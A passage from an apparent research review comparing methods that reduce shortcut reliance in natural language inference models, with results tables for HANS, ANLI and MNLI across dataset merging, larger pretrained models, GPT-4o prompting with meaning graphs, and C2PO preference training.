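| Training data | HANS | Mean of seven challenge scores | Generalisation average | ANLI | MNLI |
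|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0 | 77.8 | 62.0 | 29.4 | 87.4 |
| MNLI and SNLI | 73.3 | 79.4 | 61.7 | 28.3 | 87.4 |
| MNLI, SNLI and DNLI | 75.1 | 79.3 | 61.8 | 30.3 | 87.7 |
| All four | 77.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 49.2 | 87.7 |

With all four datasets, six of the seven challenge scores rose, and the score on the swapped pairs stayed the same. Three of the four transfer scores also rose, and the fourth fell by 0.2. Few of the methods discussed so far improve so many test sets, and this one requires no knowledge of the shortcuts.

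However, some of these gains are in-distribution. Over half of the rise in the challenge mean after adding SNLI to the training data came from the SNLI hard subset, which is then in-distribution. The rise of almost 19 points on ANLI after adding ANLI is also an in-distribution gain.

The rise in the generalisation average is harder to dismiss, and nearly all of it came from adding ANLI, the smallest of the four datasets. A model trained on ANLI alone had done worse on most tests, so ANLI's examples seem to work best as a supplement to ordinary ones. Because Liu and colleagues added ANLI last, the results don't show whether MNLI and ANLI together would have been enough for a similar rise.

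They also tried weighting the four datasets differently. Giving small datasets more weight made little difference. Giving more weight to datasets that had produced better models raised the generalisation average to 64.0 and the ANLI score to 51.2%, but lowered the challenge mean to 80.2. Those weights came from scores on the same test sets, which gives the method a slight advantage.

### Larger and better-pretrained models

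Replacing BERT-base with RoBERTa-large improved more scores than any method that kept BERT-base. With ordinary MNLI training, the change raised the challenge mean from 72.4 to 81.5 and the generalisation average from 58.0 to 66.1. All seven challenge scores and all four transfer scores rose. HANS accuracy rose from 63.8% to 80.0%, a larger gain than the debiased ensemble's.

Size is only part of the reason. RoBERTa-base had a higher challenge mean than BERT-large (77.8 against 75.7), so better pretraining appears to have mattered more than extra parameters. A stronger model may identify the real relationship between two sentences more often and so rely on shortcuts for fewer pairs, which would raise accuracy on both challenge sets and transfer datasets.

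Changes to the data still help better models, but less than they help weaker ones. Wu and colleagues trained four models on MNLI and on the version that adds new pairs to the original ones.

| Model | Challenge mean, original MNLI | Challenge mean, new version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 71.2 | 74.3 | 3.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 77.6 | 79.9 | 2.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | 80.9 | 81.9 | 0.9 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 81.9 | 83.2 | 1.3 |

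BERT-base's best result with the new data, 75.4, is below RoBERTa-base's result with the original data. Merging datasets had less effect on RoBERTa-large than on RoBERTa-base. The large model's generalisation average rose by 1.1 points, but its HANS accuracy was almost unchanged, at 79.6%.

### Prompting large language models

A large language model can do NLI from written instructions, without training on MNLI, but a change that improves its results on one test set can still worsen them on another. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) gave GPT-4o premise–hypothesis pairs with and without Abstract Meaning Representations, graphs meant to record who did what to whom independently of the wording. They expected the graphs to make the model rely more on meaning and less on surface features.

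| Input to GPT-4o | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 91% | 82% |
| Sentences and graphs | 75% | 87% |
| Graphs only | 68% | 70% |

Adding the graphs raised GPT-4o's accuracy on HANS by 5 points and lowered its accuracy on MNLI by 16. Sentences with the same meaning can have quite different graphs, and these differences led GPT-4o to answer "non-entailment" more often. This shift, rather than better reasoning, explains the gain on HANS, where the model usually errs by predicting entailment too often. On MNLI, the same shift causes mistakes. Debiased BERT models showed a similar shift, although GPT-4o's came from the prompt, without any training.

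The graphs did not help a fine-tuned BERT either. Averaged over ten runs, its HANS accuracy fell from 52% to 47% when the input included the graphs as text and to 49% when a graph network encoded them, while its MNLI accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the baseline.

Prompts can also introduce shortcuts. Users often include a few solved examples, and if the hypothesis in every entailment example repeats the words of its premise, the model may infer that word overlap means entailment. The review *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes these acquired shortcuts from preferences that a model has before it sees any examples. It cites many studies in which larger models were no less prone to shortcuts than smaller ones, and some in which they were more prone. One possible reason is that larger models learn more from the examples in a prompt,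 including accidental patterns.

This is consistent with the results for RoBERTa-large, because a larger model can be more accurate overall and still be more easily misled by a skewed set of examples. It also means that a prompted model's score depends partly on the prompt, so an evaluation across several test sets would have to keep the prompt fixed.

### Fine-tuning large language models

*C2PO* (Feng, An and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest HANS score for a debiased large language model in these studies, 99.6%, using the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. C2PO is a form of preference training, which teaches a model to give one response a higher probability than another. It targets social stereotypes as well as shortcuts such as word overlap.

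For each training question, GPT-4o first wrote a sound chain of reasoning that led to the correct answer. It then rewrote the chain to reach a wrong answer by following a named shortcut. If Δ is the difference between the model's scores for the sound and the biased reasoning, based on the average log-probability per token, the loss is

0.7 · [−log σ(Δ)] + 0.3 · [max(0, 1 − Δ)]²,

where σ is the logistic function. The first term rewards preferring the sound reasoning, but its effect fades as the gap grows. The second continues to push the two scores apart until the gap reaches 1.

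Feng and colleagues compared C2PO's 99.6% with six other preference-training methods, which scored between 51.2% and 99.0% on the same 14-billion-parameter model, and with GPT-4, which scored 65.1%. They don't report the model's score before preference training, so the gain from C2PO is unknown. A related model half the size scored 57.1% untreated. One of the other methods raised this to 81.6%, and adding C2PO to that method raised it to 93.7%.

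HANS was also one of the sources of the 15,388 training examples. Feng and colleagues kept the training and test examples separate, but McCoy and colleagues' experiment with added HANS-like pairs showed that a model can learn the HANS templates without learning the general skill. The 99.6% result is therefore weak evidence that C2PO has removed a general reliance on overlap.

The effect on MNLI is unclear because the paper gives two very different scores for what appears to be the same model, 98.1% in the main results and 65.9% in the comparison with GPT-4. The scores on the other five benchmarks are identical in both places. A score of 98.1% would be well above RoBERTa-large's 89.9%, and 65.9% would be well below ordinary BERT's 84%.

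Three of the competing methods also scored between 86.8% and 97.7% on HANS but about 65% on MNLI. A model would score about two thirds on MNLI if it recognised entailment perfectly but never distinguished neutral from contradiction. Training on HANS, which has only two labels, could encourage this, but checking would require the accuracy for each label, which Feng and colleagues don't report.

Neither the GPT-4o experiment nor *C2PO* includes ANLI or any of the NLI transfer datasets, and HANS is the only NLI challenge set in either. They therefore can't show whether debiasing a large language model for overlap affects its use of other shortcuts. To find out, a researcher would have to test the same model on a suite like that of Liu and colleagues before and after training, and keep HANS templates out of the training data.
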